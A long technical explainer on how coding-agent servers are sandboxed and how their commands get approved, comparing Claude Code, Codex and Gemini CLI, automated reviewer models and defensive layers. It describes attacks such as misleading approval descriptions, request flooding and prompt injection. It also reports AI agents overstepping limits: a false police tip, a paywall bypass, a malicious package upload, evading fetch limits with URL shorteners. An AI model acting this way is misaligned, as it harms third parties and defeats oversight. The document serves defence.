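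The 33 current and former users most often complained about having to set up their tools again, getting network ports to work and sharing files with the host. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 yes-or-no tests of a sandbox's built-in features, such as opening a port while the sandbox is running or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, three other microVM tools, each passed 12.

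Prasakis designed SideKernel, chose the tests and scored the results, though the scoring criteria were fixed beforehand. The scores give every test equal weight and measure neither speed nor resistance to attack. SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

A high score does not necessarily mean a stronger boundary, because many of the tested conveniences are connections through it. For example, when a program in SideKernel opens a network port, the port automatically becomes available on the Mac. This saves the developer a step, but it also lets a hostile agent offer a service there. Prasakis acknowledges that SideKernel denies by default only selectively, for the sake of usability. That trade-off seems reasonable for someone who would otherwise use no sandbox, but poor for someone moving from a stricter sandbox.

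SideKernel protects credentials better. A proxy on the host adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent can use the model while the credentials stay outside the virtual machine. SideKernel's network control is cruder than that of its four competitors, which all let the user allow a list of other sites. In SideKernel, the user can only block everything except Claude's service or leave the network open.

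The tests also revealed a small incompatibility that affected all five tools. When a developer edited a shared file on the Mac, a program watching that file inside the virtual machine received no notification. Programs that rebuild a project whenever its source changes may rely on such notifications. Because the guest system is Linux, developers also can't use SideKernel to test native Mac applications, which an agent under Seatbelt can run directly.

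### Agents that come without a sandbox

Some agents leave isolation entirely to the user. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that Hermes, OpenCode, Pi and Mistral Vibe include no operating-system isolation of their own. Codex and Gemini CLI have it built in, and Claude Code has it as an option.

The study's April edition suggested that the largest projects built sandboxes. The July edition, which covers more systems, contradicts this, because Hermes and OpenCode are both large and have no native sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code and that building one is a choice about where to put effort. Hermes puts its effort into scanning for injected instructions, and OpenCode into analyzing the text of shell commands. Neither method replaces a sandbox, because neither controls the programs that a command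 launches.

Pi's developers deliberately leave out a sandbox. They argue in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a real danger, as the helpers that run outside Claude Code's sandbox show. But a partial sandbox still stops some attacks, and a user who never reads Pi's documentation runs it without isolation or a warning.

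Hermes can run commands in a container instead of on the host. It then skips its checks for dangerous commands, since a command that deletes everything would delete only the container's files. Hermes keeps the checks if the user has mounted a host folder in the container.

A protection in an agent's source code may not be active on a given machine. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. Administrators can make this an error instead. Codex refuses to run a command if the platform can't enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is the safer default for an agent server, where a warning may go unseen.

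### A virtual machine with a writable workspace

Moving the `payroll` tests into a microVM would protect the developer's kernel and keep most of the home folder out of reach. It would not stop the build script attack if the virtual machine could write directly to the developer's copy of the project. The hostile package would change the script inside the virtual machine, the change would appear on the host at once, and the developer would run the script there the next morning. The package would not need to escape the virtual machine, because the machine was configured to allow those writes.

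This is the normal arrangement, since developers want to see the agent's changes in their editor. SideKernel mounts the current folder for writing automatically, and so does the usual command for starting Docker Sandboxes. Docker's documentation says this mode has "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". The agent can even change a file outside the folder if the workspace contains a hard link to it, which is a second name for the same file.

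Docker offers two alternatives. A sandbox without a mount has no access to a project folder on the host, so the user has to move the work in and out some other way. In clone mode, the virtual machine has read-only access to the repository, and the agent works on a private copy. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to merge. Git doesn't transfer hooks with commits, so any hook the agent planted in its copy stays there.

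Clone mode prevents changes to the repository, but programs can still read it. The read-only mount includes files that Git ignores, such as `.env`. A hostile program could misuse this permitted access without escaping the sandbox.

A changed build script can still reach the host in a commit, but the developer has a chance to notice it before merging. Docker advises treating the agent's files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* also tells its developers that the sandbox doesn't replace reviewing the agent's changes.

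An attack can spread from one task to the next through leftover files, without touching the host. Docker's virtual machines keep installed packages and other changes after a restart, so a program installed from a hostile repository during one task could still be there when the next begins. NVIDIA recommends creating a new environment for each task, or at least rebuilding long-lived ones on a schedule, such as weekly. An agent server that reuses one virtual machine to save start-up time loses some of the isolation between tasks.

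## Per-operation approval: the steps between a proposed command and its execution

Per-operation approval happens after the model proposes an operation and before the server carries it out. Docker advises reviewing an agent's commits, but that review happens after the agent's commands have run. Approval can stop operations that a sandbox permits, such as a push to the wrong branch, but only if the approver checks each request carefully.

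The sequence of checks that one operation must pass is its approval chain. A full chain has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | If the step is missing or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | The model outputs a tool call, which has no effect yet | The model's output takes effect at once, and no later step can stop it |
| 2. Parse | The server turns the text into a definite operation, with a program, arguments, folder and task | A rule may check one part of a command and miss another |
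| 3. Apply rules | Rules return deny, ask or allow | A person has to decide about every command, or nobody decides about any |
| 4. Answer | A person or an automated reviewer answers each "ask" | The server has to guess the answer |
| 5. Bind | The server ties the answer to that operation and that task | Approval for one command can let another one run |
| 6. Run | The server runs the stored operation | A server that asks the model for the command again may get a different one |
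| 7. Record | The server saves the operation, the decision and who made it | Nobody can tell later whether a person, a rule or a reviewer let the command through |

### Turning text into an operation

If the server checks only how a command begins, a rule that allows `npm test` also allows `npm test && git push`, which publishes code. Claude Code therefore splits a command at operators such as `&&` and checks each part. According to Anthropic, the command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and a single part can block it by matching a deny rule or trigger a prompt by matching an ask rule. Claude Code also checks the command inside wrappers such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. If it can't fully parse a command, it prompts the user.

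Even careful parsing misses some commands, because the same instruction can be written in many ways in a shell. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which has the same effect. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and directs users to the sandbox for limits that must be enforced.

The server should also resolve file paths before it asks for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a Wiz Research report of approvals in which the dialog showed one file but, because of a symbolic link, the agent changed another.

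### Three commands and one set of rules

Suppose the developer of `payroll` writes three rules. The agent may run `npm test`, it must ask before `git push`, and it may never use `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' work. Any command that no rule mentions requires a question. The following pseudocode applies the rules and handles the answer:

```
decide(task, command):
    parts = split_at_operators(command)
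    if the split fails: return ASK
    found = empty list
    for each part in parts:
        if part matches a deny rule:         add DENY to found
        else if part matches an ask rule:    add ASK to found
        else if part matches an allow rule:  add ALLOW to found
        else:                                add task.default to found
    return the strictest entry in found      # DENY, then ASK, then ALLOW

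handle(task, command):
    operation = store(task.id, task.folder, command)
    decision = decide(task, command)
    if decision is ASK:
        answer = ask_client(operation, digest(operation), time_limit)
        if answer is YES and answer.digest equals digest(operation):
            decision = ALLOW
        else:
            decision = DENY
    record(operation, decision)
    if decision is ALLOW:
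        record(operation, run(operation))
```

A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the operation changes.

- `npm test` has one part, which matches the allow rule. The server runs it without asking.
- `npm test && git push origin main` has two parts. The first returns "allow" and the second "ask", so the server asks about the whole command. If the developer refuses, the tests don't run either.
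- `git push --force origin main` matches both the ask rule and the deny rule. Deny outranks ask, so the server refuses and the developer never sees a prompt.

If the model wrote the last command as `git -C . push --force origin main`, none of the rules would match. The server would then use its default, "ask", and the developer could still refuse. If the default were "allow", the command would run. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, recommends a default of "deny" for untrusted or production runs of its agent tools.

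### Approving one exact operation

An operation may wait minutes for the developer's approval. If another part of the program can change it during that time, an attacker can have the developer approve something harmless and then run something else. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could measure in eight whether the call that ran matched the approved one. In four of those eight, it could differ. The change could come from the code that resumes a paused run, from a hook or from the stored history.

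To ensure that it runs only the operation the user approved, the server stores the complete operation before asking, sends its digest with the approval request, and compares digests before running the stored copy. The approval should also name the task, expire after a set time and work only once. Without those limits, approval for one push could later permit a second push, or one from another task.

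Binding doesn't help if the approval request is misleading. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that a user has asked to email a report to their boss. An attacker controls the agent, which adds a hidden recipient and leaves that recipient out of its description. The researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When trusted code produced the description from the actual call, all 15 refused. Across a wider set of attacks, the models caught 30 percent with the agent's descriptions and 98 percent with the trusted ones. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't measure how often a person would notice the hidden recipient.

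For shell commands, the server can show the command itself next to any summary. Claude Code's prompt does this, showing "Run the test suite" above `npm test`. The user's answer must arrive through a channel the agent cannot write to, since a compromised agent could otherwise approve its own request.

A digest of the command doesn't cover the files the command uses, so the digest of `npm test` stays the same when somebody changes the test script. Similarly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, although approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

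Approval records matter most after something has gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex can export logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections it allowed or refused. When other software reports suspicious activity, OpenAI's security staff use these logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do. Kodathala and colleagues found no runtime whose approval records an outsider could verify, so an investigator has to trust whoever kept the log.

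### Once, for a session or permanently

In Claude Code, a plain "yes" covers one operation. An approval for file edits can last until the session ends. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that repository, including its worktrees.

A lasting approval can save a rule that allows more than the command on the screen. For `npm test`, the lasting approval option in the prompt covers `npm test *`, which allows any arguments. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

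Gemini CLI ties lasting approvals to its approval modes, which are, from most to least restrictive, `plan`, `default`, `autoEdit` and `yolo`. According to Google's *Policy engine*, an approval saved in one mode also applies in the more permissive ones. A tool that the user has permanently approved in `default` mode therefore isn't automatically allowed to run in the read-only `plan` mode. An approval saved in `plan` mode applies in all modes, because Google treats it as a deliberate decision to trust the tool.

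Codex saves permanent command approvals in a rules file in the user's home folder. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an "allow" rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without prompting. One click can therefore remove both the sandbox and the approval prompt for that command.

A lasting approval covers operations that the person hasn't seen, and a server that keeps it in shared state may also apply it to other tasks. In a study of 16 people reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The study tested ConLeash, a system that limits each lasting approval to a boundary such as one folder. Participants granted lasting approvals more often with ConLeash, but each one permitted less than the ordinary "Always Allow", which covered everything the tool could do.

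### Approval modes in three agents

| | Gemini CLI | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule wins | The one with the highest priority | The strictest | The strictest |
| Usual interactive behavior | Asks before most file changes and shell commands | Asks before a command leaves the sandbox or uses the network | A second model reviews commands (`auto`), or the user approves them (Manual), depending on the plan |
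| Fewer questions | `autoEdit` approves some file changes | `granular` asks some kinds of question and refuses the rest | `acceptEdits` approves file edits and common file commands |
| No questions | `yolo` allows all tools | `never` keeps commands within the chosen sandbox | `dontAsk` refuses anything that needs a prompt, while `bypassPermissions` allows nearly everything |
| "Ask" with nobody present | Becomes a refusal | The interactive program stalls | Becomes a refusal in `dontAsk` mode |

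Gemini CLI ranks its rules by who wrote them, then by a number from 0 to 999. Built-in rules have the lowest rank, and rules from an administrator have the highest, just above the user's. If an administrator's rule with priority 20 allows a command and the user's rule with priority 100 denies it, the command runs, because the administrator's rule scores 5.020 and the user's scores 4.100. In Claude Code or Codex, the deny rule would take precedence. Anyone who copies rules from one agent to another should check for such conflicts.

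The same arithmetic suggests a user's deny rule still holds in `yolo` mode, because the rule that allows all tools there is built in. Google also has a rank for workspace rules but says it currently has no effect. This is inconvenient for teams, but it also means a repository can't approve its own commands.

Codex used to have a policy called `untrusted`, under which it asked before running any command that might change something. Version 0.149.0 removed this policy in August 2026. Crosley found that a leftover `untrusted` setting stops Codex with an error, so users are not moved to a looser policy without noticing. Under the replacement, `on-request`, Codex does not ask about commands that stay inside the sandbox, which makes the quality of the sandbox more important. In projects that the user has marked as untrusted, however, Codex asks about every command unless a rule allows it.

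Claude Code's `auto` mode became the usual starting mode on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a project's settings cannot turn on `auto` or `bypassPermissions`. In `bypassPermissions` mode, deny rules still block operations and ask rules still prompt for approval.

Gemini CLI treats every "ask" as a refusal when nobody is present to answer. Claude Code does the same in `dontAsk` mode, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it also refuses when a background subagent would have prompted. The interactive version of Codex waits for an answer under `on-request`, so Crosley recommends the `never` policy for unattended jobs. A refusal can make a job fail, but the operator can prevent that by listing the commands the job needs in advance. Treating "ask" as "allow" would remove a restriction that somebody set deliberately. Before April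 2026, Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode had a similar effect because it ignored parts of the allowlist.

### Putting the question to a remote client

An agent server can't show an approval prompt itself, so it has to pass the request to another program. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building Claude's agent into other software, first checks hooks and rules. It can then pass the call to `canUseTool`, a function that the developer of the surrounding program writes. TanStack's tools add the request to the event stream the server already sends to the client. The operation then waits for an answer, as it does in the Codex App Server.

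The request should contain the task's identifier, the exact operation, the folder and the digest. The server should accept an answer only from a caller who is allowed to control that task, as it would for a cancellation. Other tasks can continue while the server waits for the answer.

Sometimes the developer doesn't answer, perhaps because they have closed their laptop. The server should set a time limit and treat silence as a refusal. Waiting forever is safe as long as nothing runs, but somebody who approves the push the next morning may not know that the branch changed overnight. After the time limit, the server can either keep the whole task paused or tell the model that nobody answered, so the model can do other work. It should ignore a late "yes" to the expired request. When the client reconnects, the server can ask again and show the current state.

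According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't run an operation if its automated reviewer times out or returns an answer that Codex can't read.

### A prompt every 11 seconds

The main objection to approval is that people stop reading the prompts. Suppose a developer supervises eight tasks that each propose 40 commands an hour. If every command needs approval, the developer gets 320 prompts an hour, or about one every 11 seconds, and reading them properly would leave no time for anything else.

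Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most proposed commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when asked about a whole piece of work.

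In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, which may explain part of the low refusal rate but doesn't readily explain why it fell during a session. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer.

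*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. Some incidents involved both. Many prompts show only a raw one-line command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative form in use.

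*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced ones, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may still be paying attention, but to the work as a whole instead of each command. This can catch an agent going in the wrong direction, but if a single command deletes a database, an interruption comes too late.

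Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. An agent that offered to approve a command permanently after ten clicks could therefore create a rule based on approvals the user gave because they were tired.

A compromised agent could deliberately wear people down by flooding them with approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven runtimes for a limit on the number of requests during a run, and none had one. Their own defense sets a limit, but flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials against a simulated human approver.

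### Asking less often

An agent server can reduce the number of prompts by running commands in a sandbox and asking for approval only when a command needs to leave it. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The same cut would reduce the 320 prompts an hour in the illustration to about 51, or one every 70 seconds.

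Automatic approval is only as safe as the sandbox's rules. Under Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile, for example, it would remove the last chance to stop a command from stealing a private key.

Rules that allow routine commands also reduce prompts, but they need to be narrow. A rule for `npm test` allows one job, while a rule for every command that begins with `python` allows any Python program. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had a similarly broad rule. One user had permanently allowed the command that starts another Codex with all protections off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program.

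People without a software background may gain little from writing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

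The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group that wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior than the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked. Developers may choose better rules for commands they know well, though the broad `python` rules suggest they also take shortcuts.

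### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's `auto` mode and Codex's Auto-review use a second model to decide approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. Claude Code's reviewer checks most shell commands and network requests, while Codex's checks only operations that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer has nothing to check under the `never` approval policy.

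Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. The drawback is that the reviewer can check a script the agent has just written, but not the contents of one that came with the repository.

The review starts with a quick check that errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean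 up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history.

The published tests give these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
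| Codex | Synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |

The tests used different cases and versions, so the results in the table don't establish which reviewer is better. The 17 percent figure is the only one based on real behavior, but it comes from about nine missed actions. Codex's miss rate rises from 0.7 to 9.8 percent when the test also includes deletion and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were too minor to block.

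Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against Claude models in `auto` mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. The reviewer in `auto` mode accounts for little of Claude's result, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded when Claude Code ran without it. For Codex, the rate without Auto-review or a sandbox was 19.03 percent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

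Automated review reduces interruptions far more than sandboxing alone. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer handled the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At that rate, the developer with eight tasks would get about one question every ten hours.

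After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the user may have objected to the purpose of the action, in which case a different command with the same purpose is no improvement. To limit repeated attempts, Codex stops the run after several refusals, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In headless mode, however, Claude Code leaves the blocked action undone and continues, so an operator who wants the job to stop at that point has to arrange it separately.

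Trębacz and colleagues found during testing that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to production systems. Claude Code users can combine automated and personal review, because their ask rules still prompt in `auto` mode. The `payroll` developer could leave routine commands to the automated reviewer and personally decide whether to allow each `git push`, which might happen only a few times a day.

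## Harmful operations that every other boundary permits

Suppose the developer of `payroll` asks the agent to tidy up the project, and the model proposes deleting a folder of test data that looks like leftovers. The developer made that data by hand this morning and hasn't committed it to Git, so no other copy exists. Workspace trust permits the command because the developer trusts the project, task isolation permits it because it belongs to the right task, and the sandbox permits it because it changes files only inside the workspace. No attacker is involved; the model misjudged what the folder was for.

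### Deciding by place

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Workspace trust, task isolation and sandbox rules decide by place. They allow or refuse an operation according to the folder, task, file or network address it involves.
2. Every job needs some places, and the operator has to allow those for the job to succeed.
3. Some harmful operations use only places that the job needs.
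4. The three boundaries therefore allow these operations. To prevent the harm, a person or program has to check the operation itself, or the operator has to grant the job less. Otherwise somebody has to be able to undo the result.

The first premise is slightly simplified, since Seatbelt also distinguishes kinds of request. A profile can allow a program to change files in a folder but not delete them. Such a profile would have saved the test data, but it would also break most builds, which constantly delete temporary files. A program could also still empty a file without deleting it.

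Operators can improve most on the second premise, because they usually allow access to more places than the job needs. For example, an agent that only reviews code does not need write access. But an agent that repairs code must be able to change it, and that same access lets the agent ruin the code.

The third premise holds because the harm often depends on facts that a list of folders and addresses doesn't contain. Deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup, publishing a package is fine if the release is ready, and sending a form is fine if its contents are true.

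The conclusion doesn't establish that approval works, because a tired person who accepts every prompt provides no check on the operation.

### Eight operations and four layers

The table assumes that each layer works as intended. The sandbox confines shell commands, limits writes to the workspace and allows connections only to allowlisted addresses. A careful person sees every proposed command before it runs.

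| Operation | Workspace trust | Task isolation | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting uncommitted work in the workspace | No: it covers settings, not commands | No: the folder belongs to the task | No: the job needs to write there | Yes, if the person knows there is no copy |
| Sending source code to a permitted address | No | No: the files belong to the task | No: the address is on the list | Yes, if the prompt shows the content and the recipient |
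| Publishing a package with a valid credential | No | No: the credential belongs to the task | No: the package index is on the list | Yes |
| Submitting a form on a public website | No | No: no other task is involved | No: the job needs the site | Yes, if the prompt shows the text |
| Writing outside the workspace | No | Only for other tasks' folders | Yes: no rule allows the write | Only if the command reveals it |
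| Reading another task's files | No | Yes, if the operating system separates the tasks | Only if the profile restricts reads | Only if the command reveals it |
| Starting a tool server defined in a stranger's settings | Yes: the agent ignores the settings | No | No: such servers often run outside it | No: the model has proposed nothing yet |
| Reading a private key during an approved test run | No | No | Only if the profile restricts reads | No: the prompt shows only `npm test` |

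Approval is the only layer that stops the deletion, the upload, the publication and the form submission. It protects poorly against damage done inside a program the person has already allowed to start, where only the sandbox can still block a request.

Pirch and colleagues attacked four OpenClaw-style assistants, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Their results fit several rows of the table. An outsider could overwrite the program files of OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. The same attack failed against the other three, which ran with sandboxing. But the sandboxes didn't keep users apart, and an attacker could extract another user's data from all four assistants.

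An attacker could also make all four assistants send messages to people they had no reason to contact, even NemoClaw, whose network filter stopped it from fetching arbitrary web pages. The assistant needs its messaging service to talk to its own user, so the filter presumably has to allow that service's address whoever the recipient is.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports a case of harm through permitted access, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

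In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. The model submitted an invented statement suggesting it might have information about the case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

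The model's job was to visit such pages, so a rule about addresses could have excluded the police site only if somebody had known in advance that it would come up. Anthropic had also told the model which operations to avoid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that these instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms.

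The instructions therefore listed forbidden operations and allowed everything else, and only the model enforced them. A program that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped harmless example tasks, such as searching a shop's catalog, because many search boxes are forms.

A person who saw the site and the text would probably have refused, since the model had no basis for the statement. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, so evidently nobody was reviewing submissions as they happened. The police learned of it in October and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". If investigators had followed up the tip in July, they would already have lost that time by October.

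Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and built a tool that blocked all the described cases in tests. The developers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would block new ones. Turning off internet access is more certain to work, but Anthropic can't run tests that need the live web while access is off.

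The report describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. Some of the other cases went beyond permitted access. In one, a model exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case closer to the police tip. Claude requested an access token for a dashboard and used it to get aggregate vote counts that are normally sold for a fee. An address rule that let the agent read the dashboard would also have allowed this.

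None of this shows how often an ordinary coding agent would do such things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The model was working on a hacking challenge with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so that rate doesn't apply to a job like repairing `payroll`. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does as standard in these tests.

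### Code that runs before the first proposal

In other cases, a boundary based on location would have stopped harmful operations that approval could not. The April 2026 flaw in Gemini CLI meant that a folder's variables could cause code to run before the model had proposed anything, so even someone who read every prompt carefully would have had nothing to refuse.

The same applies to hooks and to the commands that start local tool servers. NVIDIA lists both among the dangers that remain after an operator has restricted network access, changes to configuration files and writes outside the workspace. Those restrictions keep the agent from planting a hostile hook, but one may already be in the repository when the developer downloads it.

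A network client can also bypass the approval chain if the server has an entry point that leads directly to a shell, as OpenCode's did. An operator who relies on approval alone assumes that everything the server runs has passed through the agent loop.

Approval and location-based boundaries therefore can't replace each other. But other methods can do some of what approval does, which matters most for servers that run unattended.

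### Credentials for one task

An agent can't publish a package without a publishing credential. Many agents have one because they inherit the developer's environment variables and can read the files where tools store keys. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials, then adding only what the current task requires. Ideally, a credential broker, a separate program that the agent can't directly access, issues short-lived tokens on demand.

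For `payroll`, a task that repairs a failing test might get a one-hour token that can only read the repository and push to one branch. A hostile package that steals the token can't use it to publish a release, or use it at all after it expires. The developer doesn't have to answer a prompt, and the limits also apply to programs that an approved command starts.

Most of the effort is in setting this up, because somebody has to work out what each kind of task needs. The broker is also another program to maintain and a valuable target for attackers. A token can expire in the middle of a long job, and some services offer only broad credentials that last for months.

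A narrow credential also doesn't prevent misuse of a dangerous permission that the task needs. A release job must be able to publish, so even a token that covers one package and expires after ten minutes can be used to publish the wrong version of that package. The limits do protect the company's other packages.

Some harmful operations don't use the developer's credentials. Deleting uncommitted work requires only write access to the folder, and the police form was open to anyone. In the vote-count case, Claude obtained a token during the job, so limiting the credentials it started with would not have stopped it.

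### Limits on network addresses

A network allowlist stops a hostile program from sending stolen code to a server that isn't on the list. NVIDIA also advises restricting which servers can answer the agent's domain-name lookups, because the lookups can carry data out.

But you can usually tell little from an address about who receives the data, because a code-hosting site or storage service has millions of accounts behind a few addresses. The security firm Oasis Security described a weakness that let a compromised agent upload a Claude user's data to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file service, using only the default sandbox permissions. Operators can't block the provider entirely if the agent's model runs there, because the agent has to send it source code to do its work.

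Short-lived credentials probably wouldn't have stopped this upload either, because sending data to an attacker's account generally requires the attacker's credential, not the user's. A proxy could help if it replaced any credential in a request with the user's own, so that uploads could reach only the user's account. The proxy would then be checking part of the operation as well as its destination.

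Even a list of exact pages can leave a gap. Willison (2026) writes that Claude's page-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. This is much stricter than allowing whole websites, but Ayush Paul still found a way to extract private information through the tool. According to Anthropic's October report, Claude sometimes got around limits in its fetch tool by using URL shorteners, which give a web page a second, shorter address.

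Pirch and colleagues suggest adding filters inside applications, which could restrict which accounts a tool may contact or which functions of a service it may call. This would address the messages to strangers that NemoClaw's filter let through. But each service needs its own rules, and Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker can switch to any channel without them.

Allowlists take little work to maintain for a job with predictable needs, such as a build that downloads packages from one index. They take more work when dependencies move to new addresses, because the build fails until somebody updates the list. For research on the open web, a useful list may be impossible to write. Allowlists don't protect files in the workspace, and a list that includes the package index doesn't stop the build from downloading a bad release.

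### Snapshots that somebody can restore

If the server had copied the workspace before starting the task, the `payroll` developer could have recovered the test data in a few seconds. Such a copy, called a snapshot, saves the state of a folder, a disk or a whole virtual machine. It lets the agent work without interruptions and lets the developer undo many harmful changes, whether an attacker, a bug or the model's own judgment caused them.

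In their experiments, Pirch and colleagues installed each assistant in a virtual machine, saved a snapshot of the clean state, and restored it before every attack so that nothing left over from one test could affect the next. An agent server could do the same between tasks.

Snapshots take up storage, and restoring a whole machine discards the good work done since the snapshot along with the damage. The server has to keep snapshots where the task's commands can't delete them, and keep them long enough for somebody to notice the loss, which may take weeks if the missing file is rarely opened. Making a Git commit before each task takes less storage, but it leaves out files that Git ignores, such as local databases and `.env` files.

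Some evidence suggests that this protection is worth having. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarizes an Anthropic report on Claude Code tests, in which the rates of destructive behavior were 40 to 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 to 25 percent for the later Mythos Preview. Part of the model's session was fixed in advance. Such setups tend to put a model in situations where destructive behavior is likely, so the rates are much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary work. The later model did much better, but not by enough to make backups unnecessary.

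Restoring a snapshot can't retrieve anything that has left the machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, during a security test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected.

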